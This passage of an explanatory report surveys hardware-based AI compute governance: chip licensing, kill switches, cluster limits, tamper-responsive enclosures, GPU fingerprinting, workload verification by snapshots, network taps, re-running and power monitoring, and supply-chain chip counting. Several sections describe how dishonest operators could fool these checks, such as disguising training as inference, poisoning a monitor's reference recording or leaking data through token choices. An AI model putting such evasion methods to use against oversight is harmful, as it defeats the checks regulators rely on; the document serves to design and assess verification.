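However, cycle counts measure how long a chip worked, not what kind of work it did. A chip that spent a week recommending videos might show the same total as one that spent a week training a language model. More detailed counters could help tell them apart, but outsiders could also use them to infer what a customer's program is doing, so Nvidia turns off its performance counters in full confidential mode. A separate developer mode leaves them on, and the attestation report shows when that mode is selected, as ACM Queue explains.

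Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence already reports how heavily customers use their GPUs, but the readings pass through software on the owner's server, so they are weak evidence if the owner is dishonest. A simple signed cycle counter could probably be ready at about the same time as Petrie's licenses, since the design for those licenses includes one. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) warns that existing counters, meters and secure memory would attract far more attackers if governance depended on them.

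Remote disablement, or a kill switch, would let a chip run until it received an order to stop. Disconnecting the chip would easily defeat this, because the order would never arrive. Under a licensing scheme, a chip without a license stops even when it's offline. A reader commenting on *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) raised a related doubt about kill switches: the computer that houses a GPU also handles its network traffic, and could discard the order.

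Nvidia says its chips have no kill switch. It could probably add one through firmware, since it restricted cryptocurrency mining on some GPUs in 2021. Petrie expects licensing to be simpler than those restrictions, because the chip wouldn't have to detect what kind of work it was doing. A plain stop command wouldn't require that either.

The Chip Security Act is unlikely to lead to kill switches or licensing. The wording quoted by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, excludes any requirement for mechanisms that may hinder a chip's capability or functionality. A license that stops the chip when it expires seems to fit that description.

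### Limits on connecting chips

A cluster limit would let people use powerful chips but make it impractical to combine many of them for training. It relies on training having to move much more data between chips than other uses do. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast links inside each group and a very slow connection to everything outside.

Suppose a group's outside connection is limited to 10 megabytes per second. Serving chatbot users a million pieces of text a second, at four bytes each, takes only 4 megabytes per second. To join other groups in training a model with 100 billion parameters, the group has to exchange gradients, the corrections each group calculates for those parameters. At two bytes per correction, one exchange is 200 gigabytes and takes more than five and a half hours. Ten thousand exchanges would take over six years. The ordinary network link of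 a single Rubin GPU could carry one exchange in about a second.

Developers can lower this barrier by compressing the corrections or exchanging them less often. The permitted group size also has to fall as chips improve. At full theoretical speed with eight-bit numbers, 128 H100s would take about 12 years to complete a training run of 10^26 operations, while 128 Rubin GPUs would take about 17 months.

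Scher and Thiergart think engineers could probably build such limits with minor modifications to existing technology. Their version relies on physical access to the data center, since an operator could otherwise add a faster cable. A chip with the limit built in would have to recognize approved neighbors and ignore all others. Signed messages could make this possible in principle, but the chip would then need protection against rewiring by its owner.

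### When the owner is the attacker

A chip's owner can study it in private for months, controlling its power and temperature, recording what passes over its cables, and destroying a few chips to learn how to attack the rest. A company defending a website can notice an intruder and close the connection, but a regulator may never learn that an owner is attacking a chip.

Nvidia's confidential mode is designed to protect against software attacks and basic physical ones, such as putting a recording device on the connection between the GPU and the computer. Nertney and Mandakolathur list "sophisticated physical attacks" as out of scope. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel (2026) point out that laboratory instruments such as focused ion beams and laser scanning microscopes could be used for these attacks. They think an attacker might be able to extract a chip's keys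 this way.

Petrie prioritizes stopping attacks that someone could repeat cheaply on thousands of chips. A state might still find a slow, chip-by-chip attack worthwhile, for example to fake the presence of a few hundred chips.

Outside researchers have had trouble judging how strong the existing protections are. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) pieced the design together from scattered and incomplete public information. The researchers modified the only open-source component, a part of the driver, and experimented on the system. They found security weaknesses and reported them to Nvidia, but could offer only informed speculation about the components they couldn't access. Their work doesn't show that anyone has extracted a key from the GPU's fuses, but a government relying on the system would have to trust Nvidia's claims about parts of it.

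The GPU's protection also depends on the computer around it. The evidence a customer checks combines a report from the GPU with measurements from an Intel or AMD processor, so an attacker who defeated the processor's protections might not need to break the GPU's. Any weakness could also affect location checks. Nvidia's location feature relies on the GPU's confidential computing functions, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*.

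### A guard inside a sealed box

One response is to put the chip in an enclosure that reacts when somebody opens it. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose sealing each AI chip and its memory inside such an enclosure, along with a second, simpler chip called a guarantee processor. They call the whole system a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG.

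The guarantee processor sits between the AI chip and everything outside it, so it can inspect all the instructions and data going in and out. It can sign statements about what it has inspected, for instance that a model's training used less than a certain amount of computing, without revealing the details. Guarantee processors on many chips could combine their records to support a statement about one large training run. With different firmware, they could also enforce rules, such as requiring safety tests during training or a license for very large jobs.

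If somebody tries to break in, the enclosure erases the secret keys. It could also blow many fuses on the AI chip and ruin it permanently. The parties could agree to let the owner, a regulator or a group of states change the rules. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the guarantee processor might have to install an update every three months or stop the AI chip from working. That would spread security fixes quickly but also give whoever signs the updates a great deal of power.

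*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) compares several kinds of enclosure. A tamper-evident enclosure shows marks after a break-in, like the seals inspectors put on nuclear material. It works if inspectors visit and don't need to learn of the damage right away. A tamper-responsive enclosure acts immediately, which matters more for a chip that might go uninspected for years. In a third design, the chip derives its secret key from measurements of the enclosure, so drilling a hole changes the measurements and the chip loses the key.

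Existing chips don't have any of this, but Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then add it to chips already in use. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some form of the system is feasible but expect early versions to compromise on security and on how sophisticated the rules can be.

Heat is one of the harder engineering problems. In Nvidia's confidential computing tests, each B300 had a power limit of 1,100 watts, about as much as a small electric heater uses. Cooling plates and pipes have to carry that heat out without giving an attacker a way in. False alarms could also be expensive. If a bump during delivery triggered an enclosure's defenses, they could destroy a chip worth tens of thousands of dollars, and the buyer would want to know who would pay.

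### Fingerprints from manufacturing

Another response is to identify a chip without a stored key. SEMI's *Stopping Counterfeits with Physics* explains that factories can't make two chips exactly alike, because materials and processing vary at microscopic scale. These variations can serve as a fingerprint for an individual chip, whereas the traces that Unemployment Labs found in Chinese models point only to a family of chips.

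Early work on GPU fingerprints raised a privacy concern. Laor, Mehanna and colleagues showed in *DRAWNAPART* (2022) that a website could help track visitors by timing small drawing tasks on their GPUs. Even devices with the same hardware model and software differed slightly in speed.

Tee and Happel adapted the idea to AI chips. Their program makes the processing units inside a GPU race to read and increase a shared counter. The order in which they reach it varies from chip to chip, and the program records that order over many rounds as a fingerprint. The verifier also sends a number, called a seed, which changes the delays in the race. Each seed produces a different fingerprint, so the owner can't record one and reuse it after moving the chip.

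Researchers tested the method on 24 rented H200s. For each of two seeds, they ran the program ten times on each chip, using eight runs as the stored record and two as the test. A single test run matched the right chip 98.8% of the time, and taking the better match from two runs raised this to 100%. The method needed no new hardware, so it could in principle run on chips already in use. El Español, relaying a report in IEEE Spectrum, describes fingerprints as one layer of evidence that could be combined with keys and location checks.

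The experiment was small, so the 95% confidence interval for its 100% result extends down to 98.5%, which would allow 1,500 errors among 100,000 chips. Larger fleets would also contain more chips that resemble each other. Tee and Happel did not establish whether a fingerprint stays the same through years of use, transport and changes in temperature. The verifier would also need a reference fingerprint for each chip, recorded by running the program before sale or in front of an inspector.

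Timing may be a more serious problem. Each run took about 2.9 seconds, while a location check depends on differences of a few milliseconds. A smuggler who made the program run 1% faster, for example by raising the chip's clock speed, would save 29 milliseconds, enough to hide the roughly 26 milliseconds a signal needs to travel from Singapore to Shenzhen and back. Tee and Happel say that further work would have to rule out both faster versions of the program and software that imitates the chip. For now, the method looks more useful to an inspector in the same building who wants to know whether a server contains the chips on the seller's list.

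A thief who stole the verifier's stored answers could use them to impersonate the chips. In February 2026, the MIT AI Hardware Program described a manufacturing method for fingerprint authentication that keeps no secrets on an outside server. The method changes how factories make the chips, so it can't help with those already sold.

### The backdoor dispute

China's Cyberspace Administration summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged "backdoor safety risks" in its H20 chip, including tracking and remote shutdown, TechInformed reported. Nvidia replied that its chips have no backdoors that would let anyone control them remotely. About a week after the summons, a senior US official mentioned discussions of software or physical changes to chips that would improve location tracking, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (2025). The remark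 gave Chinese buyers a reason to worry about later chips, though it is not evidence that the H20 contained such features.

Nvidia's position is "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." AI Frontiers reports that some critics compare location verification to the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip with built-in government access that the US government proposed in the 1990s. They worry that a feature built for one government's use gives hackers and other governments something to attack.

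Supporters answer that iPhones already have location features and that owners can remotely disable a stolen one. The comparison shows that the technology is ordinary. But phone owners use these features for their own benefit, while under export controls they would be used against chip owners who may not want them.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund has a better reply. It argues that a backdoor means hidden, undocumented access, which doesn't describe a published location check whose code customers can read. Such a check also gives nobody the power to run or stop programs on the chip. This answers the objection to pings fairly well, but it is a much weaker defense of licensing and kill switches, because a foreign buyer could know exactly how they worked and still object that another government could shut down its data center.

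With licensing, honest customers' chips could stop working even if the regulator took no action, for example because of a dispute, a cyberattack on the licensing office or a long delay. In *This Chip will Self-Destruct*, Kellerman asks whether the rest of the world would accept such risks. Some buyers would probably turn to Chinese chips, which would weaken the controls that licensing was meant to enforce.

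Designers can reduce these risks. Petrie suggests requiring several regulators to sign each license, so that a thief who stole one key couldn't forge licenses. Requiring only two of three signatures would prevent a single regulator from blocking a license. FlexHEG's designers want the system to be fully open to inspection, and they keep the self-destruct mechanism separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely. But whoever controls firmware updates could still change what the chip does. A buyer would need a say in approving those updates, or at least enough time and expertise to examine them first.

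### Who would have to build this

| Mechanism | Main skills |
|---|---|
| Root of trust and keys | Circuit design; cryptography; secure handling of keys in factories |
| Protected execution | Processor and driver design; encryption of chip-to-chip links |
| Licenses, meters and remote disablement | Firmware engineering; design of counters and secure memory |
| Cluster limits | Network engineering; experience with large training runs |
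| FlexHEG | Processor design; firmware; anti-tamper packaging; cooling |
| Fingerprints | Low-level GPU programming; statistics; chip physics |

These skills have to be combined in one product. A firmware engineer can write a correct licensing program that an attacker still defeats by disturbing the chip's clock signal. A packaging engineer can design a strong enclosure that no cooling system fits. Features that require new silicon also compete for space and power. Continuous location tracking would need low-power components that a chip might not otherwise have, as a security specialist at the chip-design company Synopsys explains in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*.

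The work also needs people who try to break the security mechanism. Petrie wants researchers unconnected to the chip makers to do this, because a manufacturer has an interest in keeping the mechanism cheap and unobtrusive. But Nvidia keeps the inner workings of its GPUs secret, so Tee and Happel developed their fingerprint largely by trial and error. They say that proprietary knowledge would greatly help in testing the fingerprint's security. Independent testers would therefore need access to confidential designs, as well as enough chips to destroy some in testing.

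## How could inspectors check what a data center computes?

Inspectors may know that a building holds 10,000 genuine AI chips without knowing what the chips are computing. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* gives three examples of claims that a company or state might need to prove: that its chips run only inference, that they run a specific model that has passed agreed tests, and that a training run uses the declared code and data. Amodo is a hardware engineering firm that develops verification equipment.

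To support a claim about an approved model or a declared training run, the operator can hand over records, and inspectors can repeat some of the work to check that the results match. Proving that chips only run inference is harder, because inspectors have to rule out everything else the chips might have done. Signed reports from the chips could help in every case, but a hostile state might extract the signing keys, so researchers have also looked for evidence outside the chip.

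### Snapshots of a training run

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, described how inspectors could check a training run after it had finished. While a model trains, each chip's memory holds some of the model's weights, the numbers it learns, and every training step changes them. In Shavit's design, firmware pauses the chip at random moments and saves a copy of the weights to the operator's storage. The firmware also computes a hash of the copy, a short code that anyone with the same file can compute and that changes completely if the file changes at all. Inspectors get only the hash, which doesn't reveal the weights. If the operator later produced different weights, their hash wouldn't match. The timing has to be random because an operator who knew the schedule could load harmless weights just before each snapshot.

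The operator also keeps a transcript of every run. It contains the settings, the training data in order, and full copies of the model saved at intervals, called checkpoints. Inspectors choose some chips at random, collect their hashes, and ask for the transcript behind each one. They then pick a few pairs of neighboring checkpoints, train the earlier one in each pair on the listed data, and check whether the result is very close to the later one.

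Suppose a company has 100,000 H100s and secretly uses 3,800 of them for 30 days, enough for a run of about 10^25 operations. If each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, about 95% of the 3,800 will have saved at least one that month. A chip picked at random from the whole fleet then has a 3.6% chance of holding evidence, and inspectors who examined just over 60 chips a month would have a 90% chance of finding some. Shavit gives these yearly totals for a 90% chance:

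| Operations in the secret run | Inspections a year, 100,000 chips | Inspections a year, 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^23 (the size of GPT-3) | 24,300 | 2.4 million |
| 10^25 | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.3 × 10^26 | 60 | 6,020 |

Larger training runs are easier to catch because they occupy more chips, while faster chips make inspection harder because a secret run needs fewer of them. Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors could monitor the whole world for runs of 10^25 operations, assuming 10 million chips three times as fast as the H100. For comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, had 280 inspectors in 2021. Nvidia now counts tens of millions of its chips in approved countries, so monitoring would take more people today unless inspectors looked only for larger runs.

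A forged transcript is the main danger. Researchers have fooled early versions of the checkpoint test, and a state that had broken a treaty might spend more on a forgery than on the original run. Shavit suggests making the operator log a hash of its data and settings before training starts, when the operator can't yet know what weights a random snapshot will capture. Inspectors could also keep some of their tests secret, as nuclear inspectors do. Nobody had proved that such checks were secure when Shavit wrote, and two years later *Verifying International Agreements on AI* still listed detecting faked code and data as an open research problem.

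Snapshots also work only if inspectors know which chips are training AI models. The same chips can do other work, such as climate modeling, and Shavit saw no reliable way to tell it from training, so some chips would have to be exempt. The guarantee would then cover only the chips that the operator let inspectors monitor.

### Recording traffic at the data center's edge

A network tap needs no special firmware because it sits on a cable outside the chip. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway designed to record everything entering and leaving a data center. Guards or cameras would have to make sure no other cable, radio or disk carried data out.

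When a packet of data reaches the gateway, a processor calculates a hash of its contents and sends only the hash to the inspectors. Neither side has to trust the processor. A passive optical splitter, a piece of glass that divides a beam of light, gives the operator a copy of whatever the inspectors receive, so the operator can confirm that no secrets are leaving with the hashes. The inspectors have their own splitters to check the other steps.

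The gateway also has to stop the operator from smuggling out results in places that the hashes don't cover. The sender can freely choose the values of some packet header fields and could hide a message in them, so the gateway overwrites these fields with random numbers. To prevent either side from choosing the numbers, each first commits to a secret value, then both reveal their values and the gateway combines them. The gateway also releases packets on a fixed schedule, because the gaps between packets could encode a message.

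Cankaya and colleagues have not built the gateway. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, with parts costing less than salaries. Their software simulation handled only 39 megabits per second, but other engineers have built similar traffic-cleaning devices that keep up with a 100-gigabit-per-second link.

A gateway at the edge of a data center can't monitor what happens inside, so a secret training run could go ahead, but its owner would struggle to get the finished model out. Taps on the cables between chips would give more direct evidence. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes comparing the traffic on those cables with the declared work, though it lists this analysis among the unsolved problems.

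### Re-running random samples

Inspectors can then challenge some of the recorded hashes. The operator brings the matching data to a trusted cluster, a small group of chips that both sides have vetted and cut off from outside networks. The cluster checks that the data match the hashes, repeats the computation, and reports only whether the results agree. To check that a data center is running an approved model, the cluster would run that model and compare its answers with those the data center sent out.

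Inspectors don't need to repeat everything. If the operator has falsely declared a share *p* of its work segments and inspectors re-run *k* of them at random, then:

chance of catching at least one false segment = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If 1% of the segments are false and inspectors re-run 300 at random, the chance that none of them is false is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so inspectors have about a 95% chance of catching at least one. The total number of segments hardly matters, so 300 is enough for a hundred thousand segments or a hundred million. Re-running 300 of a million equal segments takes 0.03% of the original computing.

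Inspectors need more challenges to catch misreporting that affects fewer records. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that catching misreporting in 0.1% of records with 96% confidence takes 3,200 challenges. The calculation assumes that the operator commits to its records before learning which ones inspectors will check, and that re-running a false segment always exposes it. If re-running exposed a false segment only half the time, the number of challenges needed would about double, for example from 300 to 600.

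### Why two honest runs disagree

Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the answer. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds 1,000 and 4 first, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. AI chips keep more digits, but they add huge numbers of values, and the order can depend on the type of chip, the software, and how many other customers' requests the chip is processing at the same time.

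*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) cites an experiment in which a language model received the same prompt 1,000 times and gave 80 different answers, even though it always picked the most likely next token (a word or piece of a word). A single different token can change the rest of the text. An inspector who checked only whether a rerun gave the same answer would therefore accuse many honest operators.

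DiFR gets around this by feeding the operator's answer into a trusted copy of the model and checking which token the copy would have picked at each position. Models normally pick tokens partly at random, so the operator must also disclose the seed, the number that starts its random number generator. With the same seed, more than 98% of tokens match. Rounding usually changes a choice only when two tokens were nearly tied, so the method scores how far the operator's token fell behind the copy's choice. A different model produces wider gaps. Inspectors average the scores over many tokens and compare them with scores from machines they know ran the right model correctly.

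In tests, this method needed only 300 tokens to distinguish a model almost perfectly from a copy compressed to four-bit numbers. Re-checking an answer is also three to five times faster than writing it, because the chip can process all the tokens at once. The method is weaker when inspectors have to accept several kinds of hardware. When one model ran on both A100s and H200s, the differences between honest runs were large enough to partly hide a small change in how randomly the operator picked tokens.

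Checks on training allow for rounding in a similar way. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a protocol for customers who pay a company to fine-tune or run a model. The protocol uses a hash to confirm that nobody has altered the stored records, then recomputes a block of the work and accepts the result if the error is below a limit that depends on the number format. Each block starts from a recorded state, so rounding errors don't build up over the whole run and several machines can check different blocks at once.

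Any tolerance in a check leaves a dishonest operator some room to cheat. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that an operator could hide about 0.1 bits in each token by choosing among answers the check would accept. At that rate, 200,000 GPUs each producing 2,000 tokens a second could leak 40 megabits per second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Faking hardware failures to send a code would leak only about a kilobit a day.

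Software that always adds numbers in the same order would close most of this gap. Cankaya and colleagues report that DeepSeek released such software for a leading model in 2026, apparently with little loss of speed. Repeating a computation exactly still requires the same kind of chip and a full record of how the operator grouped its requests. Cryptographers can also prove a computation correct without repeating it, but Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that needs about 44 minutes to prove that a small model computed a single token correctly.

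### Accounting for the remaining hours

Re-running samples can confirm that declared work happened, but it cannot detect a job the operator did not declare. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests compute accounting, in which inspectors add up the confirmed work and check whether the remaining chip-hours would be enough for a violation. For example, 10,000 H100s provide 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. If inspectors can confirm 6.9 million, the other 300,000 would allow at most about 10^24 sixteen-bit operations, around 1% of a 10^26-operation run.

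An operator could get around this calculation by overstating how many chip-hours the declared work took. If work declared at 6.9 million chip-hours needed only 5 million, the other 1.9 million could go to undeclared work. Inspectors therefore need either engineers who know how fast a well-run job should be or an independent measurement of how heavily the chips were used.

*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that total energy is a poor measure of a data center's total work. Every operation uses energy, but the amount depends on the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls. An operator could do the declared work as efficiently as possible and use the saved energy for hidden work. Measurements on A100s gave a worst case in which a power meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's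 capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because the hidden work might use a faster number format than the declared work.

That worst case assumes the cheater has every advantage at once. A schedule the researchers constructed hid at least 41%. Under the strictest extra conditions, which included re-running the declared work at a known clock speed and voltage, the limit on what could be hidden fell to 5.9%. Even so, 5.9% of 100,000 H100s is equivalent to 5,900 chips working full time, which at their theoretical top speed could complete a 10^26-operation run in about six and a half months.

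### Telling training from inference

Power readings can help inspectors distinguish training from inference. In each training step, the chips make predictions, work backward through the model to find how each parameter should change, share the results and update the parameters. Inference involves only the predictions. Power dips briefly during the update because the chips are waiting for data from memory.

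In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used nine readings that Nvidia GPUs already provide, such as power, temperature and memory use, taken once a second. They built a program from 1,404 runs on nine types of GPU, and it identified training with 98.2% accuracy. Accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest disguises for training when the program had not seen them before. The program also wrongly flagged about 3% of the runs that were not training. The GPU readings, like Fleet Intelligence's, pass through the operator's software, so they would need protection against tampering.

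In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of an H200 hosted by Amodo, which avoided relying on the operator's software. From five-second recordings, their program separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data. They then tried four ways of disguising training as inference. The program detected three of them at least 99% of the time, even when its training data did not include the disguise being tested. The fourth mixed long stretches of inference with LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. The program detected this 48% to 88% of the time, and at least 98% of the time once the researchers added a rule to detect the dip in power. The four disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%.

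Inspectors can learn what the declared work looks like and question everything else, rather than learning what training looks like. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tried this on an Amodo H200 by recording the GPU's current in three states: idle, reading prompts, and writing answers. A monitor based on these recordings caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

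An operator could sabotage this monitor while inspectors were recording the reference. Part of the reference, about 28 minutes of current, set the alarm threshold. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to that part, the monitor completely missed training that was hidden by running it in the spare capacity left by inference. The monitor still caught ordinary training, so an inspector who tested it only with ordinary training would have concluded that it worked. Inspectors therefore need to control the chip while they record, and to test the monitor with both ordinary and disguised training. An alarm also shows only that the work was undeclared, since an undeclared physics simulation would set it off too.

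Kimpson's experiment used one small model on one GPU, but real training is spread over thousands. A meter on the building's power supply would be easier to install than thousands of probes. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) looked for the rhythm of training steps, which repeat about once a second as all the chips compute and then communicate together. Their method detected at least 96% of undisguised runs from five minutes of readings. The most effective disguise, varying the amount of work in each step, hid training in up to 73% of five-minute periods, but the method still detected at least 87% of such runs over a full day. In small-scale tests, varying the work this much increased the computing needed to reach the same quality by 93% to 267%.

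All the power data in that study came from a simulation, so the result still needs to be tested in a real data center. Because the method detects only a regular rhythm, it would flag other work that repeats about once a second, and it could miss training in which the chips aren't synchronized.

Traffic between chips can also help inspectors distinguish training from serving text, because training moves far more data between chips. Cluster limits could work for the same reason. A tap could measure the traffic without decrypting it, although an operator willing to risk slower learning could reduce the traffic.

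### Proving that memory is empty

An operator could hide a model in a server's unused memory until the inspectors left. To prevent this, the inspectors could ask the operator to wipe the memory and prove it. In the simplest test, inspectors send enough random data to fill the memory and then ask for it back. Random data can't be compressed, so a server that had kept a secret file wouldn't have room for all the data and would fail the test. The server must be unable to reach other machines during the test, or one of them could store the data for it.

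Inspectors could wipe the GPUs' high-bandwidth memory by overwriting it. A rack of 72 Rubin GPUs has about 20.7 terabytes of this memory, which a 100-gigabit-per-second link could fill in about 28 minutes. Inspectors would also have to deal with the rack's ordinary memory and disks. The wipe has to be almost complete, because a one-terabyte model could remain in the GPUs' memory if just 5% of it were left unwiped.

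Existing memory-erasure methods involve trade-offs, and *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (2025) compares several. One erases all the memory and has a formal security proof, but needs so much computation that it may suit only devices with little memory. Another is faster but erases only a small fraction. Two more are as fast as possible but have no formal proof and no formula for how likely a cheat is to succeed. A related technique called proof of space, which shows that a computer has set aside storage, is a poor substitute. According to *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (2024), passing such a test requires considerably more memory than the test proves has been filled, and a large part of the memory might never be erased.

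Wiping a server's memory shows only that it was empty at that moment, and the operator could reload a secret model a minute later. A wipe is more useful when combined with a network tap. If the servers start empty and the tap records everything that enters, inspectors know every input the chips had and can re-run samples of the computation to check that those inputs produce the same outputs.

### Two pilots

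Amodo is building a pilot that combines network taps with DiFR on a rack of H200s. The company is also working on packet hashing, power analysis and memory wipes. The pilot should show whether the parts work together on real traffic, which requires the taps to capture every packet and the operator to record every seed and software version. Amodo's account of the project includes no results yet, though the power experiments on its H200 produced the findings described above.

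Lucid Computing, a startup, runs a testbed of H100 servers inside a research cluster. A government-funded red team tries to defeat the verification methods. It has technical authority over the test plan and publishes its results, including failures. This addresses a weakness in most of the published experiments, in which the same researchers designed both the detector and the disguises. Kimpson, for instance, didn't test an operator who adjusted the disguise after studying the monitor. Amodo's account gives no results from Lucid's testbed.

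### What the operator pays and reveals

Most of the ongoing expense comes from pausing chips, storing records and repeating work. A checkpoint can take several terabytes, and a thousand 5-terabyte checkpoints would fill 5 petabytes. Shavit expects operators to accept an overhead of 1% of their training costs much more readily than 20%. Sampling keeps the amount of repeated work small, and collecting standard GPU readings adds almost no overhead. More detailed readings can be impractical. Rahman and Tajdari cite a monitoring method that increased running time by at least 1,200%.

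The trusted cluster may be the hardest part to provide, because it has to temporarily hold the operator's most valuable secrets and the two sides may not trust each other's chips. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues argue that states can't verify rules on data center computing today, but could within a few years if they made a serious effort to build the necessary hardware and a mutually verified data center.

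Even crude sensors can reveal an operator's secrets. Kimpson, Baker and Graham point to research in which outsiders worked out a model's architecture from a GPU's magnetic field. An operator could reasonably refuse to let a foreign government take home months of detailed power recordings. Inspectors could analyze the readings in a sealed device on site and take away only the alarms, but both sides would have to trust the device.

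### When inference is part of training

Chips that only run inference can still help train a model through reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a model attempts many tasks, a program scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the model's parameters to make successful attempts more likely. The attempts are inference. If they took 90% of the chip time, the developer could run them all in one building and truthfully declare that the chips there only did inference, while a smaller site updated the parameters.

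A power monitor in the larger building would not reveal anything wrong, but a network tap might, because the answers would flow to another data center instead of to customers, and new versions of the model would keep arriving. An agreement that allowed inference would need rules about where the outputs may go and how often the operator may replace the model. Requiring the operator to run one approved model would prevent the updates, but the operator could still use that model's answers to train a different one.

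Reinforcement learning also makes declared training harder to check. Shavit's safeguard against forgery requires the operator to commit to its data before training starts, but in reinforcement learning the model generates much of the data during training. The operator could instead commit to the tasks, the scoring program and the random seeds, and inspectors could re-run some of the model's attempts at those tasks with a method like DiFR. They would have to use the exact version of the model that made each attempt, so the operator would need to store many more checkpoints.

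Power monitors face a similar difficulty. The training that Gargiulo and Kulp recorded did not include reinforcement learning. The disguised training that was hardest for their program to detect consisted of short updates scattered through long stretches of inference. Reinforcement learning produces much the same pattern when a chip alternates between running a model on tasks and updating the model.

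## Could hidden chips, data centers or factories be found?

A state could cheat by leaving some of its chips off the list it gives inspectors. Inspectors could look for these chips by counting every chip at the factory and asking where each one went, or by searching for the buildings where undeclared chips run.

### Counting at the source

Counting chips is feasible because so few companies make the essential parts and equipment. These include TSMC, the three memory makers and ASML, the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuits. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) argues that states could use this concentration to track every new AI chip. Koopmanschap and Barten wrote it for the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit concerned with threats to human survival.

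HBM and advanced packaging are more useful to count than logic wafers. Epoch AI estimated that in late 2025, Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon were taking about 80–85% of TSMC's CoWoS packaging and nearly all the world's HBM, but only about 11% of leading-edge logic wafers. Phones, PCs and networking equipment use many of the other wafers. An extra batch of AI dies might go unnoticed among the phone chips, but whoever ordered it would still need HBM and packaging, which have few other customers.

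Inspectors could compare the records from each step. Suppose a factory processes 10,000 wafers with 60 AI dies on each, and 70% of the dies work. It should deliver 420,000 good dies. If each finished chip needs one die and eight HBM stacks, the packaging company should report about 420,000 packages and the memory makers about 3.4 million stacks. A dishonest factory could record good dies as defective. If it claimed that only 65% worked, it would gain 30,000 spare dies, but turning them into finished chips would take 240,000 unaccounted-for HBM stacks.

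Inspectors could also count and destroy the rejected dies. They need process engineers to judge whether 65% is plausible, because the share of working dies depends on the design and usually rises as a factory gains experience.

Koopmanschap and Barten propose tracking each chip from fabrication to installation in a monitored building, and halting production at any factory that inspectors cannot track. They expect this to be technically sufficient for new chips today, because a factory for frontier AI chips would be too large and complex to build secretly. They did not analyze how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

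### China's own factories

Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the main source of AI computing power in China, at least by rated speed, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Records from TSMC and the Korean memory makers would miss much of Huawei's production. Counting EUV machines would miss it too, because factories can make Huawei's 5–7-nanometer-class chips with older lithography machines.

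HBM is probably the best component to count in China as well, because it has been Huawei's main constraint. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei in 2026 and 11 times as much in 2028, as Chinese memory production grows. Nvidia would also get about nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte in 2028, so Huawei would produce about 1% as much computing power as Nvidia that year.

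One percent would still be too much to ignore. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom shipped Google chips equal to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026 alone, and 1% of that is 20,000 H100s.

Old stock makes the count harder. Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million HBM stacks to Chinese customers in December 2024, before new US controls blocked further sales. That is enough for 875,000 chips at eight stacks each. Inspectors who arrived in 2027 would have to work out how many of those stacks Chinese companies had already used, and some of the records might be missing or false.

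### A worked balance

Epoch AI has used public information to try to work out who owns the world's AI chips. It estimates total sales from chip companies' revenue, other disclosures and analysts' reports, then works out roughly how many chips each owner has. Koopmanschap and Barten used its figures to estimate how many chips could be hidden.

| Owner | Millions | What the count establishes |
|---|---|---|
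| Named companies | 15.7 | Which company owns the chips |
| Chinese customers | 1.12 | Only that the buyers were Chinese |
| Others | 3.36 | A mix of smaller known companies and unknown buyers |
| Total | 20.2 | |

The units that Koopmanschap and Barten call chips are probably H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that Google holds around 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly 25% of the world total, which would make the total about 20 million.

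Most of the 4.5 million without a named owner are not hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of them, leaving about a million unaccounted for. They treat that million as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

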